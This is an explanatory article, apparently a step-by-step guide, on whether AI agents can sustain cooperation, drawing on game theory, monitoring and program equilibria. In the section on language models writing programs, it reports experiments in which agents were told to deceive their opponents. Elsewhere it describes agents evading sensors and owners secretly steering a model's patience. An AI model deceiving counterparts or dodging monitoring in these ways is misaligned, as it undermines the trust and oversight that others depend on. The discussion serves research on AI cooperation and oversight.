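But these answers may reveal little about the models' own patience. The money was for the user, and a model with no time preference of its own could still choose a rate of about 5%, because that is sensible advice for someone who could put $100 in the bank. When Fish and colleagues stated the interest rate the user wanted, the models they tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time. This suggests an agent can adopt its user's patience, whatever its own may be. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the measured rates apply in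 other settings.

In another study, models appeared to be imitating people. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, adapted a task from experiments with people, but they give no human figures for comparison. They offered 12 models either 20 cents in four weeks or an amount in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 over eight questions. Each model had to name the question at which it would switch to waiting.

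When asked to explain its choice, DeepSeek's model replied that it had no preferences and had estimated where a typical person would switch. It had picked question 7 one time and question 5 another. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the inconsistent answers also suggest that it had no settled preference. Mazyaki and colleagues then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted their answers strongly in the instructed direction, and some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to focus on the future.

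In a third study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly. They gave Alibaba's small Qwen3 models a standard 27-question test of patience. In the human comparison group, a reward lost half its value after a delay of about 77 days. For the models, this took three to eight times as long. The models were therefore much more patient than people, but much less patient than a model that discounts at 5% a year, for which a reward would lose half its value after about 14 years.

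The apparent patience also disappeared under closer questioning. When the researchers had one of the models reason before answering and kept raising the later reward, it chose $31 now over $620 in a week, giving inflation as one reason.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Anyone who discounts at less than about 18% a year should wait. Claude Opus 4.7 chose to wait 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited 94% of the time when the later option was listed second, but only 17% when it was listed first, so its average of 55% mostly reflects the order of the options.

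Sometimes the researchers added a deadline of one, two or five years, so that only the $20,000 would arrive in time. All three of these models then took the $20,000 every time, while the small Qwen3-4B took it only 24% of the time. The more capable models can evidently follow a deadline set by someone else, even when their default preference is unclear. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also finds large differences between families of models, and some small models respond weakly or erratically to the delay and the size of the reward.

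Whoever runs a model can also change its patience by altering its internal activity. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) measured the average difference between Qwen3-32B's internal activity on short-term and long-term answers. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered questions about money. Without steering, the model chose a later reward only if it was about 2.7 times as large as the immediate one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Steering towards the long term lowered this ratio to 1.1, and steering towards the short term raised it to 8.3. For a ten-year delay, the ratios under the two settings differed by a factor of more than 56.

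The difference they used may reflect more than time preference, since long-term answers also tend to be more abstract. Even so, the result is evidence against treating patience as a fixed trait of AI. An owner might be able to raise or lower an agent's patience without retraining the model, and a partner that relied on that patience might not know it had changed.

None of these tests measures how an agent weighs progress towards its own goals, or whether it cares about what happens after it is replaced. Experiments that vary δ inside a repeated game come closer to measuring the behaviour that matters here, and Step 5 covers them.

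### Whether a successor is the same player

If an agent cares only about the six months before it is replaced, the discount rates that Fish and colleagues measured make little difference. Its δ for yearly rounds would be between 0.12 and 0.13 across their whole range. But if its successors carry on the same goals and agreements, replacement no longer ends the game, and δ returns to about 0.95 at a 5% discount rate.

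There are cases in between. *Can the AI afford to wait?* raises the possibility that an AI would accept a successor with similar goals. Let s be the share of an agent's goals, by value, that each successor keeps, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Each replacement then costs the agent only a fraction 1 − s of what it values, and the formula becomes

δ = exp(−(r + q(1 − s))t).

With a replacement every six months on average, yearly rounds and 5% discounting, the results are as follows.

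| Share of goals each successor keeps | δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Half | 0.35 |
| Nine tenths | 0.78 |
| All | 0.95 |

So the ten firms could pass the grim-trigger test even if each new model kept only half of the previous model's goals. But even if each model keeps nine tenths of the previous one's goals, only about a third of the original goals remain after ten replacements, or roughly five years.

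Shared goals are not enough to make replacement irrelevant, however, because the other nine firms must also hold each new model responsible for what its predecessor did. If they give every new model a clean record, a model that expects to be replaced soon can cheat without its successor being punished. Holding successors responsible, in turn, deters an outgoing model only if it cares what happens to its successor.

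A firm already meets both conditions to a large extent. It keeps its bank account, contracts and reputation when it changes models, much as it does when it changes managers. If its AI faithfully pursues the firm's long-run profit, the firm is the player, and q is the rate at which firms fail or leave the market. The ten firms could then be patient enough to cooperate, even with yearly rounds. But a firm that can borrow and lend at 5% has reason to discount money at 5% whether people or AIs run it, so the AI would not make it unusually patient. AI agents would be more patient than ordinary firms mainly if they had long-term goals of their own and passed them on to their successors. The AI in Yampolskiy's warning would also need to do this.

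## Step 3: Check whether cheating would be noticed and traced

A patient firm has a lot to lose from punishment, but that deters it from cheating only if the others would notice. The calculations so far assumed perfect monitoring, where every player sees what every other player did in the last round, but real producers rarely have that. With noisy public monitoring, everyone sees the same imperfect signal, such as a published pollution reading that also depends on the wind. With private monitoring, each player sees its own signal and doesn't know what the others saw.

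### The chance of detection and the delay

Suppose the other nine firms have a probability p of detecting a breach in the round it happens, and never accuse an honest firm. Once they detect one, nobody restrains itself again. A firm that cheats gains 3 now and, with probability p, loses 6 in every later round. It has no reason to cheat as long as

3 ≤ 6pδ / (1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2p).

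| Chance of detecting a breach | δ needed | Average number of rounds a persistent cheat lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 100 |

A long-lasting firm that discounts at 5% a year has a δ of about 0.95 for yearly rounds, so a 2.6% chance of detection each year is enough to deter it from cheating. An agent that expects to last one year on average has a δ of 0.35, so the others would have to catch it about 93% of the time to deter it.

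Some harms are certain to show up eventually, but only after a long delay. If a breach shows after 20 rounds, a cheating firm gains 3 in each of those rounds before it starts to lose 6. This is the same as making each round 20 times as long, so the firm will keep cooperating only if δ²⁰ ≥ 1/3, which means a δ of at least about 0.947. With yearly rounds, the lasting firm just meets this condition, and it would keep cooperating with delays of up to 22 years.

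### When a bad reading may be bad luck

False alarms make it harder to catch cheats. Much of the theory comes from research on cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to produce less so they can charge more. A cartel harms its customers, but its members have the same trouble catching cheats as the ten firms.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms can't see each other's output. They see only the market price, which can fall because a firm overproduced or because demand was weak. The cartel can still hold together if the firms start a temporary price war whenever the price falls low enough, whatever the cause.

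The ten firms could do something similar. Suppose they have a δ of 0.9 and see only one reading of the total damage. If all ten restrain themselves, the reading looks bad in 5% of rounds because of the weather. If one firm cheats, it looks bad in 50%. The firms agree to abandon restraint for two rounds after every bad reading. A firm that cheats then gains 3 but loses an expected 4.3, so nobody cheats. With only one round of punishment, the expected loss would be 2.3, which is too small to deter cheating.

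But the weather still produces bad readings, so the firms spend about 9% of all rounds doing harm to punish breaches that never happened. Each firm can work out that nobody cheated, but they have to punish anyway, because if they forgave bad readings, firms could cheat without consequences.

More patience can't remove this cost. Cheating raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points, so to deter cheating, the punishment has to cost each firm at least 3 / 0.45, or about 6.7. Honest firms still suffer it in one round out of 20, which costs them about 0.33 a round on average.

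They could avoid most of this loss if they knew whom to blame. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain the usual wide range of outcomes with noisy public signals. Their central condition is that different players' deviations can be told apart statistically, meaning that no deviation by one player produces exactly the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another.

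A single reading of total damage fails this test because it looks the same whichever firm cheats, but separate readings for each firm pass even if they are just as noisy. Suppose a firm with a bad reading immediately pays a fine of 7, split among the other nine. Cheating raises a firm's expected fine by 0.45 × 7 = 3.15, which is more than it gains by cheating. An honest firm pays an average of 0.35 a round in undeserved fines, but it also receives an average of 0.35 from the others. No firm has to cause harm to punish another.

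Cooperation is harder still to sustain when monitoring is private. If A expects B to cooperate and gets a bad signal about B, A's best guess is that the signal was wrong. B doesn't know what A saw, so A has little reason to punish B. But if A always ignores bad signals, B can cheat freely. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor, rather than only at one that the players know exactly. When private signals are independent of each other, the only such outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. Other folk theorems do allow cooperation with private signals, but their strategies may require players to know δ precisely. The AI agents described in Step 2, whose patience varies with the wording of a question, would probably struggle to use them. Publishing the readings would be simpler.

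### Why fast reactions can make cooperation harder

Fast software raises δ by shortening the rounds, which helps cooperation if monitoring is perfect. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting. These changes are equivalent under perfect monitoring but not under imperfect monitoring, where a shorter round also contains less information.

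Suppose a year of cheating by one firm raises the total damage by three times the typical random variation in a year's reading. Over shorter periods, this added damage shrinks faster than the random variation. The table shows what happens if the firms set the alarm to go off by mistake in 1% of rounds. The last column shows the least each firm must lose to false alarms for the alarm to deter cheating, ignoring discounting. For comparison, each firm gains 6 a year from cooperation.

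| Length of a round | Chance that the alarm catches a cheat | Yearly cost of false alarms to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 75% | 0.04 |
| One month | 7% | 0.5 |
| One week | 2.8% | 1.7 |
| One day | 1.5% | 6.0 |

With daily rounds, false alarms use up almost all the benefit of cooperating. A less sensitive alarm would go off by mistake less often, but it would also catch fewer cheats, so the punishment would have to be harsher. But the punishment can't take away more than everything a firm gains from cooperation.

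Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study when firms can collude. In their main model, two firms choose how much to produce. Collusion fails completely if the firms can react quickly to noisy information that arrives continuously and depends only on their total output. This holds even if the firms can pay each other. Cooperation works best with rounds of intermediate length, since very long rounds give a firm that cheats too much time to profit.

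Fast firms can replace daily checks with a yearly review of the total only if they can't see the daily readings as they come in, or can't act on them. Otherwise, a firm that has had a lucky spring knows it will probably pass the review, so it can cheat in the autumn. A firm that has had a bad spring may cut back, and the others can rely on it to do so instead of cutting back themselves. Every firm expects this, so they all cheat more from the start.

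Cooperation also depends on whether the signals are good or bad news. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain, Pearce and colleagues studied signals that arrive as occasional sudden events. When players act very often, some cooperation survives if the events are bad news, such as a spill that is more likely when someone cuts corners. None survives if the events are good news, because in most short periods nothing happens whether or not anyone cheats.

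Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a general limit on how much temptation an agreement can withstand. In any equilibrium, and for any way of cheating,

gain from cheating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ].

Detectability measures how much the cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. The variance here is the variance of the player's payoff over the course of the game. The limit holds whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects them all and tells the players what to do.

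They apply it to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. If each player's signal is right 60% of the time and δ is 0.9, both can cooperate in at most 73% of rounds, with earlier rounds given more weight. If signals are right only 51% of the time, the maximum falls to zero, but raising δ to 0.999 then lifts it to 75%. Very patient players can therefore make up for very poor information, provided the patience doesn't come from shortening the rounds. In a version of the same game with very short rounds, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that detectability and 1 − δ shrink in proportion, so the length of a round cancels out. The limit on cooperation then depends on how much the players discount each year and how much they learn in that time.

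A real cartel solved its monitoring problem partly by checking output only once a month. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to hold a target price. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American firm ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but its representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. The figures showed who had cheated, and a month was long enough to make them informative. Even the railway cartel that inspired Green and Porter's model collected figures on each member.

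### Why large groups have to watch individuals

One firm's cheating removes a tenth of the restraint in a group of ten but only a thousandth in a group of a thousand, which will probably be too small to distinguish from noise. The group can still catch cheats by inspecting individuals at random. If inspectors can visit only one firm per round and always catch a cheat they visit, p is 1/10 for ten firms and 1/1,000 for a thousand. With the same gain of 3 and loss of 6 as before, the δ needed rises from 0.83 to 0.998.

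Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, find that random inspection is close to the best a large group can do. If the monitoring system provides far too little information per player relative to the discount rate, players behave almost as if each round were the last. If it provides enough, with some extra for very large groups, random inspection sustains cooperation. They reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 version for groups in which each player's behaviour is subject to independent noise. So a monitoring system has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents it covers, unless the agents become more patient.

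Large groups are also more likely to contain someone who never cooperates. This matters most when players can't recognise each other.

### Strangers, new names and copies

Cooperation among strangers is possible in theory. In the early 1990s, the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison studied groups in which players meet at random and never learn who their partners are. If everyone who meets a defector defects from then on, one defection spreads through the group and eventually harms the player who started it, so a sufficiently patient player won't defect first.

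A player who always defects sets off the same chain reaction. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, prove that under fairly general assumptions, cooperation is impossible in large anonymous groups if a few players might be like this. Splitting into smaller groups can help, but members then miss out on dealing with everyone else. Letting players see who their partners are doesn't help much by itself, because they still have to learn how each stranger has treated others. A companion work, *Communication and Community Enforcement*, concludes that large communities also need to pass on information and punish individuals. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, find that a more forgiving version of the chain reaction is best suited to dealings where little is at stake. It handles noise and temptation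 less well than a lasting partnership does.

Punishing individuals works only if they can't easily change their names. In the first prisoner's dilemma in Step 1, a player gains 1 by cheating a cooperative partner and loses 1 in each round of punishment. If a cheat can freely take a new name, it loses nothing, and no amount of patience will make it cooperate. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined this problem for internet users in 2001. One solution is for everyone to defect against a new name for its first two rounds. A player with a δ of at least 0.62 then has no reason to cheat and change its name. With three rounds, 0.54 is enough. But honest newcomers face the same probation. If a firm gave its AI agent a new name with every model, the agent would go through probation every few months.

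Punishing a single agent may not deter a firm that runs many copies of it. Suppose a firm runs 100 copies, each under its own name, and the others refuse to deal with one copy that cheated. If the firm can pass that copy's work to the other 99, it loses almost nothing. Holding all 100 copies responsible would be a much stronger deterrent, and it is somewhat reasonable, since copies of one model are likely to behave alike. But a false accusation against any copy would then count against all of them. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being falsely accused in each round, there is a 63% chance per round that at least one of the 100 will be.

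An agent may also have no money to lose and no memory of what it did. In that case only its owner can feel the punishment, so the agent's name has to be traceable to the owner. This would also deal with the problem of clean records from Step 2, because a new model would inherit its predecessor's debts and reputation. The ten firms are easier to trace because they can't easily disguise their factories, even if they can rename their software in a second.

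### How AI could improve monitoring

AI could help with several of these problems. Cheap sensors at every plant, with software to interpret them, could replace one reading of the total with ten separate ones. If they also raised the chance of detecting a breach from 1% to 10%, the δ needed would fall from 0.98 to 0.83. Logs of what each agent did could reveal a breach years before the damage shows. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues discuss agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier that its owner can't replace at will would make it harder to escape a bad record.

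However, better technology also helps agents cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit applies separately to every way of cheating, so an agreement is only as strong as its ability to detect the best-hidden one. An agent that can search thousands of ways to cut costs may find one that the sensors barely register, such as switching to a pollutant that nobody measures. A log that a firm keeps about its own agent is only as trustworthy as the firm. Reading the agent's code, which Step 4 covers, would let others check what it is going to do as well as what it has done.

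More data can also make cooperation harder if it arrives as a continuous stream of figures for the total and every agent can react immediately. The ten firms would do better with monthly figures for each plant.

### When a few AI models advise everyone

Players can sometimes sustain cooperation even when they can't identify who cheated. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) proves a folk theorem for a setting where a few AI models each advise many clients, who meet at random and follow their model's advice. The models are the players, and each tries to maximize its own clients' total payoff. Each model observes what every client did, but not which model advised them.

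Even in a single round, shared advice can produce cooperation, but only if one model advises people on both sides of the same interaction. In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, both players lose 2 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, while a lone cooperator loses 5 and a lone defector loses nothing. If a model advises 90% of clients, those clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them all to cooperate. The model with the other 10% tells its clients to defect. On average, the large model's clients lose 2.3 and the small model's clients lose 0.4.

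With repetition, the models can discourage this kind of exploitation, but first they have to work out which model is responsible. If 1% of clients do something unexpected, any model that advises enough of them could be the cause. Shaki and colleagues solve this with secret tests. A simplified version for the ten firms, which here see exactly how many firms restrained themselves but not which ones, would work like this:

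1. The firms take turns under review. The firm under review restrains itself as usual, except in about 5% of rounds, which it picks at random and keeps secret.
2. If two firms fail to restrain themselves in the same round, the firm under review can't have done it alone. The others clear it and review the next firm.
3. If one firm fails to restrain itself much more often than 5% of the time, and two never do at once, the others punish the firm under review.

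A firm that keeps cheating while another firm is under review will eventually cheat in the same round as a secret test. That clears the firm under review, and the review moves on until it reaches the cheating firm. No other firm is running tests at that point, so nothing can clear the cheating firm, and it must either stop cheating or be punished.

The theorem shows that sufficiently patient models can get arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. This equilibrium is approximate, so a model might still gain very slightly by cheating. Group size is less of an obstacle here than it was above, because there may be only a few players even when there are millions of clients.

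The assumptions are strong, though. Clients always follow the advice and never switch to another model, and every model knows what share of clients each of the others has. The population is so large that the models can observe total behaviour without noise. The proof also needs reviews long enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a slightly higher one, so the models may have to be very patient. Shaki and colleagues describe the work as forward-looking rather than a claim about current AI systems. They defend the assumption that clients obey by citing studies in which people often follow AI advice even against their own judgement. But a client who loses money by cooperating could ask a different model.

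## Step 4: Check whether the agents can bind themselves

The punishments in Steps 1 to 3 come after the cheating, so they deter only a player who cares about later rounds. As the introduction showed with two players, a binding conditional promise works even in a single round. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up some of your own options can be an advantage if the other side knows you have done it. Leskelä mentions an example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

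The ten firms could use conditional promises too. Suppose each can bind itself to restrain its harm if and only if the other nine have bound themselves to the same rule. If the other nine sign, a firm gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal releases the others from their promise. So signing is worthwhile even for a firm with a δ of 0. The promises must be conditional because if nine firms promised to restrain themselves whatever happened, the tenth would get 9 by not restraining its own harm.

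If the promises bind, nobody has to catch cheats afterwards. But before acting, each firm has to check that the other nine promises are in force. Step 6 covers agents that bind themselves to threats.

### Contracts, mediators and other devices

Dafoe and colleagues describe two ways to get cooperation without repetition: changing the payoffs from outside and making a conditional promise binding. A contract with a penalty changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma from the introduction, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so a penalty of more than 1 removes the temptation. The ten firms would need a penalty of more than 3. They would also need a court or other enforcer that could establish who broke the contract, which brings back the problems of Step 3.

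A trusted mediator can make a conditional promise binding. Each player may hand its move to the mediator. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player. When B uses the mediator, A gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 otherwise. When B doesn't, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move anyway. A therefore never does worse by using the mediator. Step 5 covers tests of contracts and mediators with language models.

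AI agents might have more options than people do. Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself. She considers several ways AIs might achieve this:

- **Readable code.** If agents ran on compact, well-organised code, they could read it and see what each of them would do.
- **Inspected internals.** Even without readable code, agents might use interpretability tools, which are methods for working out how an AI system reaches its decisions.
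- **A jointly built arbitrator.** Agents that can't understand each other could together build a much more powerful system to judge whether their promises are sincere. It would only verify promises, which might make it acceptable to agents that would never agree on a set of laws.
- **Chains of trust.** If A understands B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their history, B can vouch for each of them to the other.
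- **Simple automatic devices.** The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack on the strength of sensor readings. Such devices are easy to understand but too crude for most agreements, and Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches.
- **Delegates with different goals.** A manager whose only task is to keep a company in its market will respond to a rival differently from an owner who wants profit. But the rival has to believe that the manager really has that task.

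Game theorists have worked out the first option in detail.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program takes the text of the other programs as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs where no player can gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described such programs in the 1980s.

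The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, they cooperate and get 2 each. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a folk theorem. According to the version in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), players can reach a set of average payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if they can produce those payoffs by choosing their moves independently and each player gets at least its minmax payoff. The theorem allows only programs that can't run for ever.

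This is nearly the same range of outcomes as in Step 1, but the agents don't need to be patient. It includes the same lopsided deals, such as the one in which B always cooperates and A defects 40% of the time. Five of the ten firms can also commit to restraint while the other five go on doing harm. That arrangement required a δ of at least 0.75 in Step 1, but here it has no minimum. Like patience, commitment makes more agreements possible without favouring the fair ones.

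Programs that compare texts are also brittle. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a trivial change to one copy, such as a different comment in its code, makes the other defect against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

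### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If its logic is sound, it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it. Vladimir Slepnev found an argument showing that two of these programs cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

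1. If there were a proof of P, both programs would find it, because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Both programs would then cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The programs' logical system can itself carry out steps 1 and 2. It can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So P is provable.
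5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs can have different source code and even be written in different programming languages. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length. With a large enough limit, the programs still cooperate.

From a selfish player's point of view, the program's one weakness is that it gets 2 from a partner that always cooperates when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore describe a version that cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. This version exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with copies of itself and with the original proof-seeking program.

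*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that programs whose designs sound hostile can cooperate, and vice versa. For example, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect sounds more generous than the one above, but two of them defect against each other. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

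*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) used a computer-checked proof to solve the open problem of what happens when the generous-sounding program meets the wary one. The wary program defects and the generous-sounding one cooperates, so the generous-sounding one gets a payoff of 0. A firm that chose its program for its friendly description could therefore do badly.

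### Simulating the other player

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove much about a program that contains a large neural network. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates unconditionally. Every program before it in the chain copies that move, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, each player's decision takes an average of 20 runs.

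Now suppose B submits a program that always defects. A's program still cooperates with probability ε, which gives B 3, and otherwise it defects, which gives B 1. B's average is

3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

B would get 2 by cooperating, so B has no reason to defect as long as 1 + 2ε ≤ 2, which means ε ≤ 1/2. With ε = 0.05, B would get 1.1 by defecting.

With general payoffs, the condition is 1 − ε ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), which is the grim-trigger condition from Step 1 with 1 − ε in place of δ. Cooper and colleagues explain that the two conditions match because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The programs simulate these rounds instead of playing them, so their owners' patience doesn't matter.

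The method can fail with more than two players. If each of the ten firms' programs simulates the other nine, each simulation can start nine more. The process is certain to finish only if 9(1 − ε) ≤ 1, so ε must be at least 8/9. But each of the other nine firms restrains itself with probability ε, so a firm that never restrains itself would then get an average of at least 8, more than the 6 it gets by cooperating.

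Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many imaginary rounds to play, and each simulated program gets a shortened list, so the simulations can't multiply for ever. They prove that such programs can produce any jointly achievable payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff. They also show that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't produce all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Computing time may also be a problem, because the basic version is certain to finish but can have an infinite average running time when ε is small.

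### Seeing only part of the other program

Firms might not want to reveal all their code. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when each program receives only partial information about the other, namely a probability for each program it might be facing.

The central theorem concerns undetectable changes. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that makes any move the player chooses, without changing what the other player sees. Then, if players don't choose their programs at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. This holds however much the players know about each other, as long as that information doesn't limit what their programs will do.

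To find out how much information is enough, Duclaux and colleagues chose eight simple programs and used computer-checked proofs to work out how each would play against every other. They then varied what share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent the information removed. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how sure a program had to be that its opponent was a suitable partner before it would cooperate.

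| How sure a program must be | Share of uncertainty removed before full cooperation is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

These figures are for information about how the programs behave. The first figure falls to 7% when the information is about how similar their code is. The change at each threshold is abrupt. At 80% caution, every equilibrium is mutual defection when the information removes 47% of the uncertainty, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 48%. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful programs became more common, and at 48% every population ended up cooperating fully.

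The exact thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs. They also depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs have to be, which affects two of the pairings. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, full cooperation still appears when programs know a lot about each other, but there is no longer a single threshold. The theorem about undetectable changes doesn't depend on the choice of programs or on the unsolved problem.

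### Language models that write and read programs

Early attempts to put these ideas into practice went badly. In a 2013 tournament, programmers entered prisoner's dilemma programs that could read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, o4-mini was still right 84% of the time, so it wasn't just relying on the names. All the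 models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

For two players, 88% would be accurate enough. Suppose A's program cooperates if it judges that B's will, and is right with probability p. B gets 2p on average by submitting a program that cooperates, and 3(1 − p) + p by submitting one that defects, so cooperating is better if p is above 3/4. But if each of the ten firms has to read nine programs, and its errors are independent, it judges all nine correctly only 32% of the time. If the firms restrained themselves only when all nine programs looked cooperative, they would get an average of about 1.9 each, instead of a possible 6. The test programs also came from a public library, and a firm that wanted to deceive the others could write something harder to read.

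Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deception in a second experiment. Agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, and revised them after seeing their opponent's previous code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score honestly, some to deceive when it helped, and some just to maximise their score. The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. The researchers then used the scores to model which type would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the agents told just to maximise their score always took over.

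The programs also analysed each other's code most in the first round, then relied more on how the opponent had played as the experiment went on. Part of the cooperation therefore probably came from ordinary repeated play.

Glass removed the code and had players describe their strategies in plain English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both descriptions and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The seven conditional strategies took the top seven places. The winner, which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other models agreed with 97.5% and 96.3% of Claude's decisions.

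These scores assume that half the money is worth about 84% as much to a player as all of it, so sharing creates a large gain. When the winning strategy met its own copy, the rule was consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking everything. Claude chose the cooperative reading, whereas the proof-seeking programs cooperated as a consequence of Löb's theorem.

Two strategies meant to support cooperation took everything from each other. One punished anyone who was generous to exploiters, in order to make exploitation less profitable. The other punished anyone who took from the generous. The same could happen to the ten firms if they bound themselves to different rules about what deserves punishment.

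In Glass's game, no player could break a promise, because Claude carried out the strategies as written. The results are therefore evidence that AI systems can understand conditional promises, but the game didn't test whether AI agents can be held to them.

### Whether real AI agents could do this

The main objection is that modern AI systems aren't readable programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one neural network can't simply take another as its input. A network may have billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A network that took in all of another's parameters would have to be larger still, and the other would then have to grow to take it in. The numbers also have no fixed meaning, because rearranging a network's internal units changes the numbers without changing what the network does.

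Even an AI itself may not understand how its neural network makes decisions. An AI that runs a firm could sincerely promise to restrain the firm's emissions without knowing what it would do if the price of clean fuel tripled. Leskelä suggests that people could be better than AIs at making credible promises, since people share an evolutionary history and have adapted to cooperate. AIs that different developers train in different ways might have much less in common.

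One reply is that the firms don't need to understand each other's AI if it doesn't make the decision itself. Each AI could instead write a short program that controls its firm's emissions, and the others could read that program. Lin and colleagues propose something similar, with language models that write their strategies as code and revise them after reading the other player's. Their agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple games, but their results in a more complex foraging task were unstable. In all four games, however, the same outcome was best for every player, so none had a reason to cheat.

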